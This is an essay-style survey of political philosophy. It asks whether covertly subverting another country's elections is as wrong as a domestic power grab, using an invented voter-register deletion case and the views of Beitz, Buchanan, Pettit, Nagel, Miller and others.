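# Is subverting another country's self-government as wrong as seizing power at home?

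## What is being compared, and what "as wrong" can mean

A domestic power grab is taking or keeping power over one's own country by illegitimate means, such as a coup or a rigged election. Foreign subversion is a state's covert or manipulative action to change who governs another country or how its people vote. Both override the political choices of the people who have to live under the result, and political philosophers disagree about whether they are equally wrong. The question is practical because outsiders intervene in some form in about one election in three, according to Bubeck and Marinov's *Process or Candidate*.

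Serbia at the end of Slobodan Milošević's rule is an example of the domestic act. Fabre (2018) writes in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* that by the 2000 presidential election, a growing majority of Serbian citizens wanted Milošević gone, and his security apparatus had violently repressed their peaceful attempts to remove him. For the foreign act, Fabre points to the 2016 American presidential election, in which, according to the US intelligence agencies, Russian authorities worked to undermine Hillary Clinton's campaign and bolster Donald Trump's.

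Real cases can be hard to classify. In the same Serbian election, the United States helped the opposition with polling and campaign research, and many believe that Milošević would have won without that help. Fabre counts such help as subversion, but under the definition above it qualifies only to the extent that it was covert or manipulative.

### Self-government and self-determination

These cases involve two goods, self-government and self-determination, which writers often call by the same name. Self-government is a people's control over who rules them and how, through procedures in which members count as equals. Self-determination is a people's claim to settle its political arrangements without outside control, whether or not those arrangements are democratic. A dictator who seizes power at home without foreign backing destroys self-government but leaves the country as independent as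 before. A foreign power that topples a hereditary monarch whom the population accepts violates self-determination, even though the country had no self-government to destroy.

The usual term in international law is self-determination. States that join the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) accept that all peoples have this right and that by virtue of it they "freely determine their political status". The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) adds that peoples may do this "without external interference". It also bars states from organising, financing or inciting subversive activities directed towards the violent overthrow of another state's regime. Secretly falsifying a voter list is not violent overthrow, but the declaration also affirms every state's right to choose its political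 system without interference "in any form" by another state.

Philosophers tend to think self-determination requires more than independence. Patten (2015), in *Self-Determination for National Minorities*, distinguishes a conception that equates self-determination with the autonomy of states from a democratic conception with two conditions. The negative condition is that outsiders do not interfere, and the positive condition is that the people have institutions through which they can take a meaningful part in shaping their own affairs. These conditions can conflict, so on this conception a foreign government that supports a democracy movement abroad may be promoting self-determination even while it interferes.

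Cohen takes an intermediate position in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* For Cohen, collective self-determination requires a political process that represents the diverse interests of those subject to the laws, a right for everyone to dissent and appeal, and public explanations that appeal to the common good. A country could meet all three conditions and still reserve public office for adherents of an official religion. It would then have self-determination in Cohen's sense without the equality that democracy demands. So when one writer condemns an intervention for violating self-determination and another defends it, they may simply mean different things by the term.

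### Northland and Southland

Real coups and foreign plots differ in so many ways that comparing any two settles little. Inventing a pair of cases removes most of these differences.

The government of Northland has its intelligence service break into an electoral register and delete the entries of 200,000 people who would probably have voted for the opposition. When these people arrive at the polling station, they find they are not on the register and go home without voting. The register is Northland's own in the home version and belongs to Southland, a neighbouring country, in the foreign version. The method, the numbers and the secrecy are the same in both.

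To keep the two cases comparable, we also stipulate that both countries choose their governments in free elections. In each version, the deletions help the sitting government of the country whose register Northland attacks, and the advantage lasts for one term. Southland's ministers don't know about the operation. If they did, they would be carrying out their own power grab with foreign help, and the foreign version would mix the two acts.

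Something close to the foreign version has happened. Fabre counts tampering with electoral rolls among the several ways an outsider can subvert a vote. The Russian government directed extensive activity against American election infrastructure from at least 2014 into at least 2017, according to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). In June 2016 Russian hackers entered Illinois's voter registration database and gained access to as many as 200,000 records. Election staff noticed nothing for almost three weeks, until server traffic jumped. The committee found that the intruders could have deleted or changed voter data but knew of no evidence that they did, whereas Northland's agents do tamper with the data.

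Moral philosophers call this way of arguing the contrast strategy. They build two cases that differ in only one factor and see whether the moral judgement changes. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out, comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin the same way, but finds the child already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith's conduct no worse than Jones's and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

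Two objections to this inference matter for Northland. Scott Hill objects that Rachels's cases are not really alike, because Jones could either kill the child or let the child die, while Smith had no chance merely to let the child die. Shelly Kagan objects that even a perfectly matched pair shows less than it seems to. A factor might make no difference in one setting and a large difference in another, because moral considerations need not simply add up. So even if the two deletions seem equally bad to a reader, nationality might still matter in other cases, perhaps only in combination with another factor.

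Five such companions turn up regularly in real cases.

The wrongdoer's office is the hardest difference to remove from the comparison. Northland's officials hold public positions that exist to serve Northland's voters, and they hold no position in Southland. Under article 2 of the Covenant, a state undertakes to "respect and to ensure" the listed rights to all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. No stipulation can remove this difference, because in the home version the wrongdoers by definition govern their victims.

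Voters' recourse depends partly on whether the attackers hold office in their own country. Under the same article, each state must provide an effective remedy even when the violators acted in an official capacity, so Northland's voters ought to have a court or an election board to turn to. Southland's voters can ask their own officials to repair the register, but they have no vote in Northland, and they may struggle to learn who attacked them. A year after the Illinois break-in, the head of the state's election board told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that nobody had yet definitively informed Illinois that Russia was responsible.

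The pair holds the other three factors fixed, but they can differ in other cases. The first is purpose. A ruler at home usually wants to stay in office, whereas a foreign government may want anything from a trade concession to the end of a war. The second is how long the effect lasts, which can range from a single term to decades of entrenched rule. The third is whether the target ever won a fair election. If not, the intervention displaces a ruler whom the people did not choose.

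### Kind, weight and verdict

Someone who asks whether the foreign deletion is "as wrong" as the domestic one could be asking whether the victims have the same kind of claim, whether the claim has the same weight, or whether the final verdict is the same, and these questions can have different answers.

The first question is whether the two wrongs are of the same kind. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry, one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes that party a duty to do it. Some claims hold against one party only, such as an employee's claim to wages from the employer who signed the contract. Others hold against everybody, such as a child's claim not to suffer abuse. If a voter's claim to stay on the register is like the child's, Northland owes the same duty to voters in both countries. If it is like the employee's,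 Southland's voters hold it against Southland's government, and their complaint against Northland must be of some other kind. That complaint may belong to them together, as a people whose affairs an outsider has meddled in, rather than to each of the 200,000 separately.

Duties can also be divided into negative duties not to do something to others, such as harm or deceive them, and positive duties to help or provide for them. In both versions, deleting voters from the register breaches a negative duty, if it breaches any. Disputes about how much aid one country owes another therefore do not settle the comparison, since Southland's voters are asking Northland only to be left alone. The home version also involves a positive duty, because Northland is supposed to maintain its own register and protect it from intruders, a service it does not owe Southland. The distinction between negative and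 positive duties is less clear for enforcement, because protecting even a purely negative right costs money, but it is clear enough for two acts of sabotage.

The weight of a claim is how strong the opposing reasons must be before someone may override it. This is different from how bad an unjustified breach would be, though the two are easily confused. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing harm, gave an example that shows the difference. A householder's right that the police stay out is easier to override than the right that strangers stay out, because the police sometimes have good grounds to enter. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a stranger.

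Electoral registers have the same structure. A government routinely has grounds to remove names from its own register, because voters die or move away, but it has no comparable grounds to remove names from another country's. So a voter's claim against their own government might be easier to override than their claim against a foreign one, yet at least as grave to violate without justification. Anyone who reports that the home version "feels worse" needs to say whether they mean that it is harder to justify or that it is worse when unjustified.

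Frances Kamm has suggested checking such impressions in the bathtub cases by asking what loss one could permissibly impose on each wrongdoer if that were necessary to undo the harm. Kamm thinks the answers differ for Smith and Jones, even though their behaviour looks equally bad at first. For Northland, we would ask how severe a penalty the 200,000 could fairly demand in each version if nothing less would get their votes back.

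An act is pro tanto wrong when there is a real moral reason against it, which stronger reasons may outweigh. Whether it is wrong all things considered depends on weighing everything relevant. Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, illustrates the distinction with an umbrella. Likely rain is a reason to take one, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason not to, but neither reason alone settles what a person ought to do all things considered. Fabre uses the same distinction, arguing that subversion can be pro tanto justified but leaving open whether it is justified once the alternatives and the long-run harms are considered.

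Suppose Southland's opposition has promised to invade a third country, and Northland's deletions keep it out of office. Someone who thinks the deletions are permissible could explain why in three different ways.

- The voters' claim stands, and the lives saved outweigh it. Judith Jarvis Thomson would call the right "infringed" rather than "violated", and the difference has consequences. A starving person who eats a stranger's pie may do no wrong overall, but still owes an apology and, if possible, compensation. Northland would owe Southland's voters something similar.
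- The voters have lost the claim by trying to use their votes for a grave injustice. This is forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own wrongful conduct, and it leaves them with no complaint.
- The claim never extended to such a case, because the right to vote had an exception for it from the start. Philosophers call this specificationism. Its critics reply that nobody could write out all the exceptions, and that it leaves the debt for the pie unexplained.

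Two people can thus agree that both deletions are impermissible while one thinks the home version would need a far stronger excuse. Conversely, voters in the two countries might have claims of the same kind and weight, yet the verdicts could differ because Northland could cite an emergency in one case and acted only out of ambition in the other.

### Four positions

On the cosmopolitan view, every person has equal moral standing and basic rights bind everyone, so Northland owes it to Southland's voters, as much as to its own, not to delete them from the rolls.

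On the statist view, some demands of justice hold only among people who share a state, so Northland's voters may have a claim on Northland's government that Southland's voters lack.

A third position is that outside interference is a distinct wrong against a people's self-determination. On this view, the foreign act can sometimes be worse because a purely domestic power grab does not involve that wrong.

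The remaining position is that people forfeit the protection their votes would otherwise have if they would use those votes to authorise grave violations of other people's rights.

Some of these positions are compatible. Fabre, for example, reaches the forfeiture position from the cosmopolitan premise that everyone's duty to respect human rights is as strong toward foreigners as toward compatriots.

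## The view that foreigners have the same claim

Fabre's cosmopolitan premise in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* does not by itself show that Northland wrongs Southland's voters in the way it would wrong its own voters. Perhaps only a person's own government can violate their right to vote, or voting is too tied to local institutions to count as a human right. A fuller version of the argument follows.

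1. Every person has equal moral standing.
2. A person's claim not to have their political choices overridden rests on features that foreigners share with compatriots, such as having aims of their own and having to live under laws they cannot easily escape.
3. A claim that rests on such features binds everyone, including people outside the claimant's country.
4. So the claim does not change with the nationality of the voter or of the person who deletes the voter's name.

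Philosophers on all sides mostly accept that people have equal standing. They disagree about what the claim rests on and whom it binds.

Voting rights usually come with citizenship, which raises a difficulty for this view. A Northlander has no right to vote in Southland, so it is unclear how the right can rest on features that Northlanders share. A cosmopolitan can reply that Southland's law settles who has a vote there, but the reason to respect that vote would apply to anyone who has to live under a government. Similarly, local law determines who owns a house in Southland, but a Northlander who burns it down wrongs the owner just as a Southland arsonist would.

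International law is less settled on this point. *Foreign Electoral Interference* (Reimann 2023) examines the practice from the perspectives of states, peoples and individual voters. For individuals, one issue is whether the voting rights in the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* bind a state acting outside its own territory. If they don't, Southland's voters may have no treaty claim against Northland, though they could still have a moral one.

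### The route from individual rights

In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1979) reaches the cosmopolitan conclusion by asking why outsiders should leave a state alone. The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff had answered that nations, like free persons in a state of nature, are moral equals, so none has a right to interfere in another's government. Beitz objects that only people, not states, think and pursue ends, so whatever protection a state deserves must come from what its members deserve.

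Michael Walzer, a political theorist, bases a state's protection against foreign interference on consent. If the members of a state have agreed to live together under it, a foreign power that overrides the state overrides their agreement. Beitz replies that hardly any government has this kind of consent, since most people are born under a government and cannot easily leave it. And if foreign interference were wrong simply because it coerces people who have not consented, ordinary government would be wrong for the same reason.

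So Beitz instead uses hypothetical consent to tell legitimate coercion from illegitimate. A government is legitimate if rational people subject to its rule would agree to it, which in practice means that its institutions satisfy the principles of justice appropriate to that society. A state's autonomy is then "the outer face" of its legitimacy. This can look like a double standard, because states must be just to deserve respect for their autonomy, while people deserve it whether or not they are virtuous. Beitz answers that the requirement on states follows from respecting all persons. A state that treats its members unjustly cannot use their claim to respect to keep outsiders away.

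It also follows, in Beitz's words, that there is "no difference in principle" between coercion by internal and external agents. On this view, a general who overthrows a just government does no less wrong for being a compatriot. John Stuart Mill had defended peoples struggling against a foreign "yoke", and Beitz asks what would make a domestic yoke more acceptable.

Colonial rule is a hard test for this position, since many people would say that it is wrong because it is foreign. Beitz instead argues that it is wrong because it almost always violates principles its subjects would rationally choose, probably including one that officials must answer to voters. Some readers will think this misses something, because even a fair-minded colonial governor would be running somebody else's country. But the explanation captures what colonial governors have in common with home-grown dictators.

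Suppose Southland holds free elections and its institutions are just in the other respects that matter to Beitz. The ban on interference then covers any use of power that interferes with the state's normal decision-making procedures, including subversion and payments to officials. In a 1999 afterword, Beitz describes a society as self-governing if some institutional mechanism lets people's expressed preferences constrain public policy. Deleting 200,000 opposition voters does the same damage to that mechanism whether the agents who do it are foreign or domestic.

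On this account, voters in the two countries have the same kind of claim, because in both cases it belongs to persons and protects their interest in living under just institutions. It is harder to show that their claims have equal weight. Beitz's cosmopolitanism holds that policies and institutions should be justified by considering impartially the claims of everyone affected. In the afterword, he distinguishes this from a view about loyalties, and allows that a cosmopolitan might let loyalty to a country influence their own conduct. That leaves some room to give compatriots' claims extra weight, but it would take a further argument to justify sabotaging other people's elections on that basis.

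Whether interference is wrong depends partly on the state it targets. Beitz would permit interference in a state that is unjust and unlikely to reform if left to itself, provided that it meets three conditions. It must promote justice, with adequate information and safeguards against self-serving conduct; it must respect other moral limits, such as those on violence; and it must not impose excessive burdens. Governments are seldom impartial about other countries, so Beitz suspects that only approval by a fairly constituted international body may provide enough assurance. In practice, a foreign government could therefore find it harder to justify intervening than a domestic reform movement would, even though the people affected have the same claim against both.

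Buchanan (2002) argues in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* that a ruler is legitimate only if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone it rules, uses means that respect those rights, and did not wrongly depose a legitimate ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry lists Buchanan among those who define legitimacy as minimal justice, but Buchanan also requires democratic authorisation where the necessary institutions exist. Political power always involves some people imposing rules on others, and if everyone is equal, there must be some reason why these few should have it. Buchanan thinks the best available explanation is that every citizen had an equal say in choosing them and in settling the most basic laws.

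None of these conditions depends on the usurper's nationality. A colonel who storms the presidential palace fails them, and so does a politician whom a foreign power installs in place of an elected president.

The conditions rest on what Buchanan calls the Robust Natural Duty of Justice, a duty to help ensure that all persons, wherever they live, have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights, as long as the burden is not excessive. Buchanan argues for it by imagining a bystander who could prevent a murder by signalling to a nearby police officer, at no risk or inconvenience. If the bystander does nothing and says they have personally violated nobody's rights, we would not believe that they regard the victim as an equal. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2007), Buchanan builds an account of international law on the same commitment to justice for all persons,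 and rejects the idea that a state may base its foreign policy on national interest alone.

Northland does far worse than a bystander who does too little, because the bystander at least violates no one's rights, whereas Northland attacks an institution that Buchanan thinks everyone has a duty to support. Northland also cannot claim that leaving the register alone would be too great a burden, since it would lose only the advantage it hoped to gain.

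However, Buchanan's account of legitimacy gives an odd result in the paired case. In the home version, Northland's government corrupts its own authorisation and so undermines its own right to rule. In the foreign version, Southland's government stays in office without proper authorisation, although its ministers are innocent, while Northland's government still has the authorisation of its own voters. The account therefore counts the innocent government as illegitimate, rather than the one that did wrong. To explain what Northland did wrong in Southland, Buchanan has to appeal to the underlying duty rather than to the conditions for legitimate rule.

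That duty gives both sets of voters the same kind of claim, and it gives no reason to discount the claim of foreigners, because it comes from equal concern for persons as such. Buchanan is less certain how much an equal say matters compared with other things. If some undemocratic arrangement protected everyone's basic interests better than democracy did, he thinks it would be difficult to show that people should have an equal say anyway. This uncertainty is no greater for Southland's voters than for Northland's.

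### The route from non-domination

Republican theorists, who draw on the tradition of the Roman republic, define freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that can interfere at will and that one cannot check. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives an order, the slave is unfree because the master could give one at any moment and nobody could stop it.

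In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit applies this idea both within and between countries. He wants a world in which no state dominates its own members and no outside body, such as another state or a multinational corporation, dominates a people. His earlier *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) also treats outside domination as a threat to a people's freedom. Cécile Laborde's *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2010) extends the concern to the global inequalities that leave some countries exposed to such domination.

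Foreign control is the clearest case of arbitrary power. A government at home usually has to contend with courts, newspapers and the next election, but Southland's voters have no such checks on Northland's intelligence service.

The republican argument also covers a case that the argument from individual rights handles less easily. Suppose Northland's agents get into Southland's voter register, look at the polls, decide that their favoured government will win anyway, and leave without changing an entry. Nobody has lost a vote, so it is not obvious whose rights Northland has violated, apart from the right to keep one's records private. On the republican view, Southland's people have a serious complaint as soon as Northland has unchecked access, because from then on they can vote only with Northland's permission. This helps explain why the Illinois break-in was alarming even though no tampering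 was found.

The extent of domination depends on how much of people's lives a power reaches as well as on how few checks it faces. If Northland's government rigs its own election, it escapes a check on everything it does for the next term, including policing and taxation. If it rigs Southland's election, it influences who governs there, but Southland's own courts and press continue to operate. Its power over Southland is less accountable than its power at home but reaches less of people's lives. The definition of non-domination gives no way to weigh these differences against each other, so it establishes neither that the foreign deletion is worse nor that the two claims have the same weight.

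Foreigners' claims may also differ in kind from citizens' claims. In Pettit's formulation, a state can dominate individual members of its own people, but the victim of foreign domination is the people as a corporate body. Taken literally, this means that a Northland voter deleted from the rolls has a personal complaint, while a Southland voter deleted from the rolls has only a share in a complaint that belongs to the whole country, including those who voted for the winner. A republican could remove most of this difference by arguing that a people's freedom matters because of what its loss does to the members, who end up with a government that an outsider chose.

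Republicans disagree about which peoples have this complaint. According to *The Domination of States*, Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against outside domination. The paper rejects this restriction, arguing that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to constitute a political order. Since Southland holds free elections, both positions condemn the deletions there. They disagree about the foreign overthrow of an accepted monarch. On Pettit's view, the monarchy has no claim to be free of outside control, while on the paper's view, the invader wrongs the monarch's subjects by making a decision that was theirs to make.

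### Does an equal vote matter only among fellow citizens?

The argument so far treats a vote as a possession that a person can lose. But a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a deleted voter loses very little influence. Perhaps the real loss is standing. An equal vote marks a citizen as the equal of the people they make laws with, and only people who share a political system have that relationship. When Northland's officials delete Northland's voters, they treat fellow members as inferiors. They cannot wrong Southland's voters in that way, because they share no political system with them.

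Buchanan gives this objection some support by arguing that citizens of a democracy owe it to one another, rather than to the government, to treat the law as a weighty reason to comply. Someone who breaks a democratically made law without good reason fails to respect fellow citizens who had an equal say in it. People in other countries had no say in making that law and are not in this relationship with the citizens who did.

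A cosmopolitan can reply that outsiders can still destroy the relationship. Imagine a stranger who forges a letter that ends a friendship. The stranger owed neither friend any loyalty, but has plainly wronged them both. Northland does something similar to Southland. Southland's citizens chose their government as equals until the deletions left 200,000 of them with no say in a choice that their neighbours make for everyone.

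This reply rebuts the idea that outsiders have no duty here, because a good can exist only between certain people and still be something everyone else has to respect. But it does not show that the two deletions are equally wrong. If one of the friends had forged the letter, that friend would have betrayed the other as well as ending the friendship. Northland's officials can betray Northland's voters in this sense, but not Southland's.

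The size of this concession depends on the source of the betrayal, which may be mostly the officials' public office. To separate office from citizenship, we can replace the intelligence service with a lone Northland hacker who has no public post. The hacker is entitled to one vote at home and no say in Southland, but takes the power of many voters in either case. It is hard to see why taking more than one's share of a joint decision should be worse than taking over a decision in which one has no share. If anything, a hacker acting abroad would find it harder to answer Buchanan's question about why some people should have power over others.

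A defender of the objection could say that fellow citizens also rely on one another to accept defeat, and that the hacker at home abuses this reliance. That seems right, and it may make the home version somewhat worse. But while it gives Northland's voters a further complaint, it doesn't weaken the complaint of Southland's voters.

The reply is weaker where there is no equal relationship to destroy. A foreign power that replaces one dictator with another does not deprive anyone of an equal vote, so a cosmopolitan who condemns it needs other grounds, such as the duty to help people gain institutions that protect their rights, or the republican objection to unchecked power.

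### What the view does not require

Someone can accept that foreigners have the same claim against subversion without thinking that they are owed the same help. Beitz argues separately for a global principle of distributive justice, and that argument relies heavily on how closely the world's economies depend on each other. A Northlander could reject that argument and still think that Northland must keep out of Southland's register. Beitz's cosmopolitanism also does not require a world government.

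The view also allows some acts of foreign subversion, as Fabre's defence of some of them shows, but it holds them to the same standard as subversion at home. Anyone who would let Northland delete Southland's voters to prevent an unjust invasion should be prepared to let a government delete its own voters to prevent one, unless they can point to a relevant difference other than nationality. There may well be one, since a government at home might, for instance, have lawful ways to stop the invasion that a foreign government lacks.

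Open persuasion differs because it leaves the choice with the voters. If Northland's prime minister gives a speech urging Southlanders to re-elect their government, they can weigh the reasons or ignore them, and no voter is removed from the register. Reimann likewise distinguishes criticising or endorsing a candidate from spreading false information and disclosing private information, and classes attacks on election infrastructure as coercive.

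Even an open intervention can be unacceptable, though. Beitz's list of forbidden interference in just states includes conditional bilateral aid, which a donor can announce publicly. *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* gives the example of the United States threatening to deny aid in connection with Lebanon's 2009 election. Such a threat hides nothing from voters, but it works by attaching a penalty to one choice rather than by giving them a better reason to make another.

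## The view that a government may put its own people first

Most people expect their government to put their interests ahead of foreigners' interests. Liberal philosophers find this harder to defend than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* entry points out that they begin from the equal moral standing of every human being but have traditionally applied their guarantees of equality only within a state's borders.

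If a government may put its own people first, perhaps Northland does less wrong by deleting Southland's voters than by deleting its own. Whether this follows depends on what justifies the priority. Its defenders tend not to distinguish four reasons: that justice holds only among people who share a state, that fellow nationals have special obligations to one another, that officials act as agents for their citizens, and that states face dangers from which no higher authority will protect them. Most of these reasons concern how much Northland must help Southlanders, and only the appeal to danger could, by itself, make it permissible to harm them.

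### Justice among people who share a state

In *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish translation of his 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2015) starts by noting that nobody deserves to be born into a poor family or a poor country. He finds it puzzling, then, that many people who want their government to correct for the bad luck of poor families at home see no similar duty towards poor countries.

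Nagel's solution is that a state has to justify to its members the inequalities its rules produce, because it makes an unusual demand on their will. It imposes its rules by force on people who mostly never chose to join it, and it also acts in their name, so they have to obey the laws and share responsibility for them as if they were joint authors. A country's immigration rules can also shape a foreigner's whole life, but the country doesn't claim to act in the foreigner's name or ask the foreigner to support those rules. It therefore need not give the foreigner's interests equal weight, provided that it respects their basic human rights.

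Nagel finds it hard to choose between this view and cosmopolitanism, but thinks the statist view is probably correct. He admits that it is very convenient for people in rich countries, but adds that this doesn't make it false.

On this argument, Northland does owe its own voters some things it does not owe Southland's. Nagel holds that people can claim democracy, equal citizenship, equal opportunity and a fair distribution of wealth only from their own state, so Southlanders cannot demand that Northland give them a vote. But the Southlanders in our case already have votes and want Northland to leave them alone, and Nagel supports them in this. He holds that rights such as bodily inviolability, free expression and freedom of worship bind every person and group, whether or not they share institutions. He also holds that a state may insist on being left alone only if it does not harm others,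 and that people engaged in a legitimate collective undertaking, such as providing themselves with law, security and social peace, have a right to pursue it without outside interference. Nagel bases such limits on the human rights of the individuals who make up each people, whereas John Rawls had based them on the equal standing of peoples.

A defender of Northland might argue that outsiders have to respect only the provision of law and order, which Northland has not disturbed. Voting is not among Nagel's examples of universal rights, and Southland's courts and police still work after the deletions. But this reading seems too narrow, because Southlanders' shared undertaking includes their way of deciding who makes the law, which Northland has sabotaged. Still, the Southland voter's complaint is now less direct, like the friends' complaint against the stranger who forged the letter.

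The legal scholar Robert Post asked Nagel whether a colonial or occupying government owes justice to the people it rules from outside. Nagel answered that it does, because it claims authority over them and expects them to support its laws. A government that secretly picks Southland's rulers claims no authority there, so it seems to escape the duties of justice that an open occupier takes on. It is hard to believe that secrecy improves its moral position. Nagel can avoid that conclusion only if the duty of non-interference is enough by itself to condemn the secret operation.

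This duty protects legitimate undertakings, and Nagel thinks liberal states have no principled obligation to tolerate illiberal ones or to transform them. His objection to a foreign government that worked against a dictatorship would therefore be weaker. Southland holds free elections, so this exception does not apply to Northland.

Michael Blake reaches a similar position on distributive justice in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001). He holds that everyone should be concerned about severe deprivation abroad, but not about the mere fact that foreigners have less. He argues that coercion threatens people's autonomy and so needs a justification they could accept. A state constantly coerces its own members through criminal law and taxation, so they can demand more from it than outsiders can.

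This gives no reason to think that a foreigner's autonomy matters less. Foreigners have a smaller claim on a state because it mostly leaves them alone, but Northland stops leaving Southlanders alone when it deletes voters from their register. It is then helping to decide who will tax and police them. On Blake's premises, Northland owes them a justification for that, and it is hard to imagine one that a deleted voter could accept. Blake's argument about coercion therefore counts against the deletions, even though it implies that Northland need not equalise incomes across the border.

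### Obligations to fellow nationals

David Miller bases the priority on nationality, which people can share without sharing a state. In *Reasonable Partiality towards Compatriots* (2005), he argues that members of a group owe each other special duties if their relationship is valuable in itself, does not depend on injustice, and would not be the same relationship without those duties. Friendship is an example, because two people who felt no more obligation to each other than to strangers would not really be friends.

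Miller thinks nations meet the same conditions. Members of a nation identify with one another and with earlier and later generations, which includes being ready to make sacrifices for each other. If that is right, Northlanders who pay for each other's schools and pensions, but not for Southlanders', are not just being selfish. They would have some of these obligations even if a war destroyed the Northland state and scattered its people.

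The partiality has to be "reasonable", however, and for Miller this means balancing it against global duties, including respect for human rights. He divides the duty to respect human rights into parts, some of which weigh much more heavily against domestic claims than others. On his view, a government has the most freedom to put its own people first when the competing duty is the positive one of protecting foreigners whose own government has failed to do so. Northland, for example, may reasonably fund its own hospitals before it repairs another country's neglected hospitals.

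Northland itself deletes Southland's voters, so the ordinary case for national partiality doesn't apply. Miller's defence of national self-determination also counts against the deletion. He bases it on people's interest in shaping the life they share with their compatriots, and Southlanders have that interest as much as Northlanders do. Someone could still argue that loyalty to compatriots sometimes outweighs a negative duty to outsiders, but Miller's account of why nations matter does not include that claim.

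### Officials as agents

A minister may have duties to citizens that do not depend on affection or shared identity. Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union after the Second World War, describes a government as "an agent, not a principal" in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985). He thinks its main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, much as a lawyer's is to a client. Those interests are military security, the integrity of the country's political life and the well-being of its people. Kennan regards them as unavoidable needs of any sovereign state, neither good nor bad, and thinks a government needs no moral justification for acting on them.

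The argument has force. I may give my own savings to strangers, but a trustee who gives away a beneficiary's savings has stolen them, however generous the motive. Similarly, officials who sacrifice their citizens' safety to keep their own consciences clean are giving up something that belongs to other people. We can accept this without thinking that foreigners matter less than compatriots.

This view also accounts for the betrayal that only Northland's own voters suffer. But it does not allow officials to treat everyone else however they like. Lawyers may bargain hard and keep quiet about the weaknesses of a client's case, but they may not burgle the opposing party's office, even if the client would benefit. The client has no right to do that and so cannot authorise anyone else to do it. An agent's role determines whose interests the agent should pursue, but it does not by itself permit the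 agent to use means that would otherwise be wrong.

Kennan says a government loses its immunity from moral reproach if its idea of national security is extravagant, or if it refuses to accept that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. He says this only about security, but he also lists the integrity of political life as a basic interest, and there is no obvious reason to treat it differently. If the same limits apply, Northland cannot justify corrupting Southland's politics by appealing to the integrity of its own.

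Kennan accepts intervention in another country's internal affairs only where the practices in question seriously injure the intervening government's interests, not where they merely offend its sensibilities. He complains that governments which demand changes abroad want a veto over other people's practices but no responsibility for the results. He has open American pressure in mind, but the complaint applies at least as well to a secret operation to choose a government for people who will have to live under it.

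In the late 1940s Kennan had supported creating an American capacity for secret operations, but by 1985 he regretted it and accepted such operations only as rare exceptions. His example was the seizure of the men who had hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, an action against kidnappers rather than voters. However, his objections mainly concerned harm to the United States: secrecy conflicts with American traditions, clouds officials' sense of what is fitting and damages the country's diplomacy. He said little about what secret operations do to their victims, and a government with a long tradition of deceit could dismiss most of his objections.

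In *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2003) defends the priority of citizens against critics who say that the United States should help other peoples even when this leaves its own people worse off overall. The critics complain, for instance, that it stayed out of the International Criminal Court and failed to stop the atrocities in Rwanda. Goldsmith replies that voters rarely support such sacrifices, and that constitutional hurdles and collective action problems make them harder still, so a theory of what democracies owe to the world has to take account of what their institutions can deliver.

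The sacrifices Goldsmith has in mind are treaties that a government cannot justify by the benefits to its own people, and humanitarian interventions that require it to give up significant money and lives. He does not deny that states can have moral responsibilities. If his argument succeeds, Northland may decline to sign such a treaty or to send troops to save foreigners. But leaving Southland's register alone requires no treaty, budget or army, so none of the obstacles Goldsmith describes prevents Northland from doing so.

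### Danger between states

In 1954 President Eisenhower appointed a panel under General Jimmy Doolittle to advise on covert political action. Barry quotes the panel's most famous passage in *Managing Covert Political Action*, a 1992 article for the CIA's in-house journal. The panel described the Soviet Union as an implacable enemy bent on world domination and wrote, "There are no rules in such a game." It concluded that the United States had to learn to subvert, sabotage and destroy its enemies by cleverer methods than theirs. The panel called this a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy" that the American people might have to accept.

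The idea has a long history. Thomas Hobbes thought that rulers without a common sovereign above them live in a state of war, in which nothing is just or unjust. One can accept much of this without giving up on morality. A government that keeps the rules while its enemy breaks them exposes its people to harm, and no international police force will come to their aid. A government that faces dangerous opponents at home can usually turn to its own courts and police. So a real emergency could excuse actions abroad that could almost never be excused at home.

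But the Doolittle panel called the policy repugnant, which suggests that it had not given up the ordinary rules. The word would make little sense if no moral reason counted against the policy. The panel's position is better read as the claim that the need to survive outweighs the moral reasons against subversion.

The permission also covers only enemies, and Southland is not one. In practice, American officials stretched it from countries that threatened the United States to countries whose voters might choose someone friendly to its enemy. Barry reports that the communist threat became such a compelling reason to act that many operations needed no more specific justification. In the 1993 version of his article, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Covert Action Can Be Just*, he adds that officials used the threat to justify coups and assassination attempts that look reprehensible in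 hindsight.

Later writers have tried to keep the appeal to danger while restoring some rules. Providence's *Covert Operations Just War or Dirty Hands* (2018) describes two schools of Christian thought that might support covert regime change. One holds that political leaders sometimes have to dirty their hands. This usually means that a leader can be right to order an act that still wrongs its victims, and then owes them something, just as a starving person who eats a stranger's pie owes the stranger something. The other school is the just war tradition, which lists conditions a government must meet before it may use force.

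In *Public Policy, Secret Action* (1989), William Colby, a former director of the CIA, takes the just war approach. He argues that covert action must be in self-defence and proportionate to the act that makes self-defence necessary. This is far more restrictive than the Doolittle panel's advice, since it rules out subversion for commercial gain, ideological sympathy or general influence.

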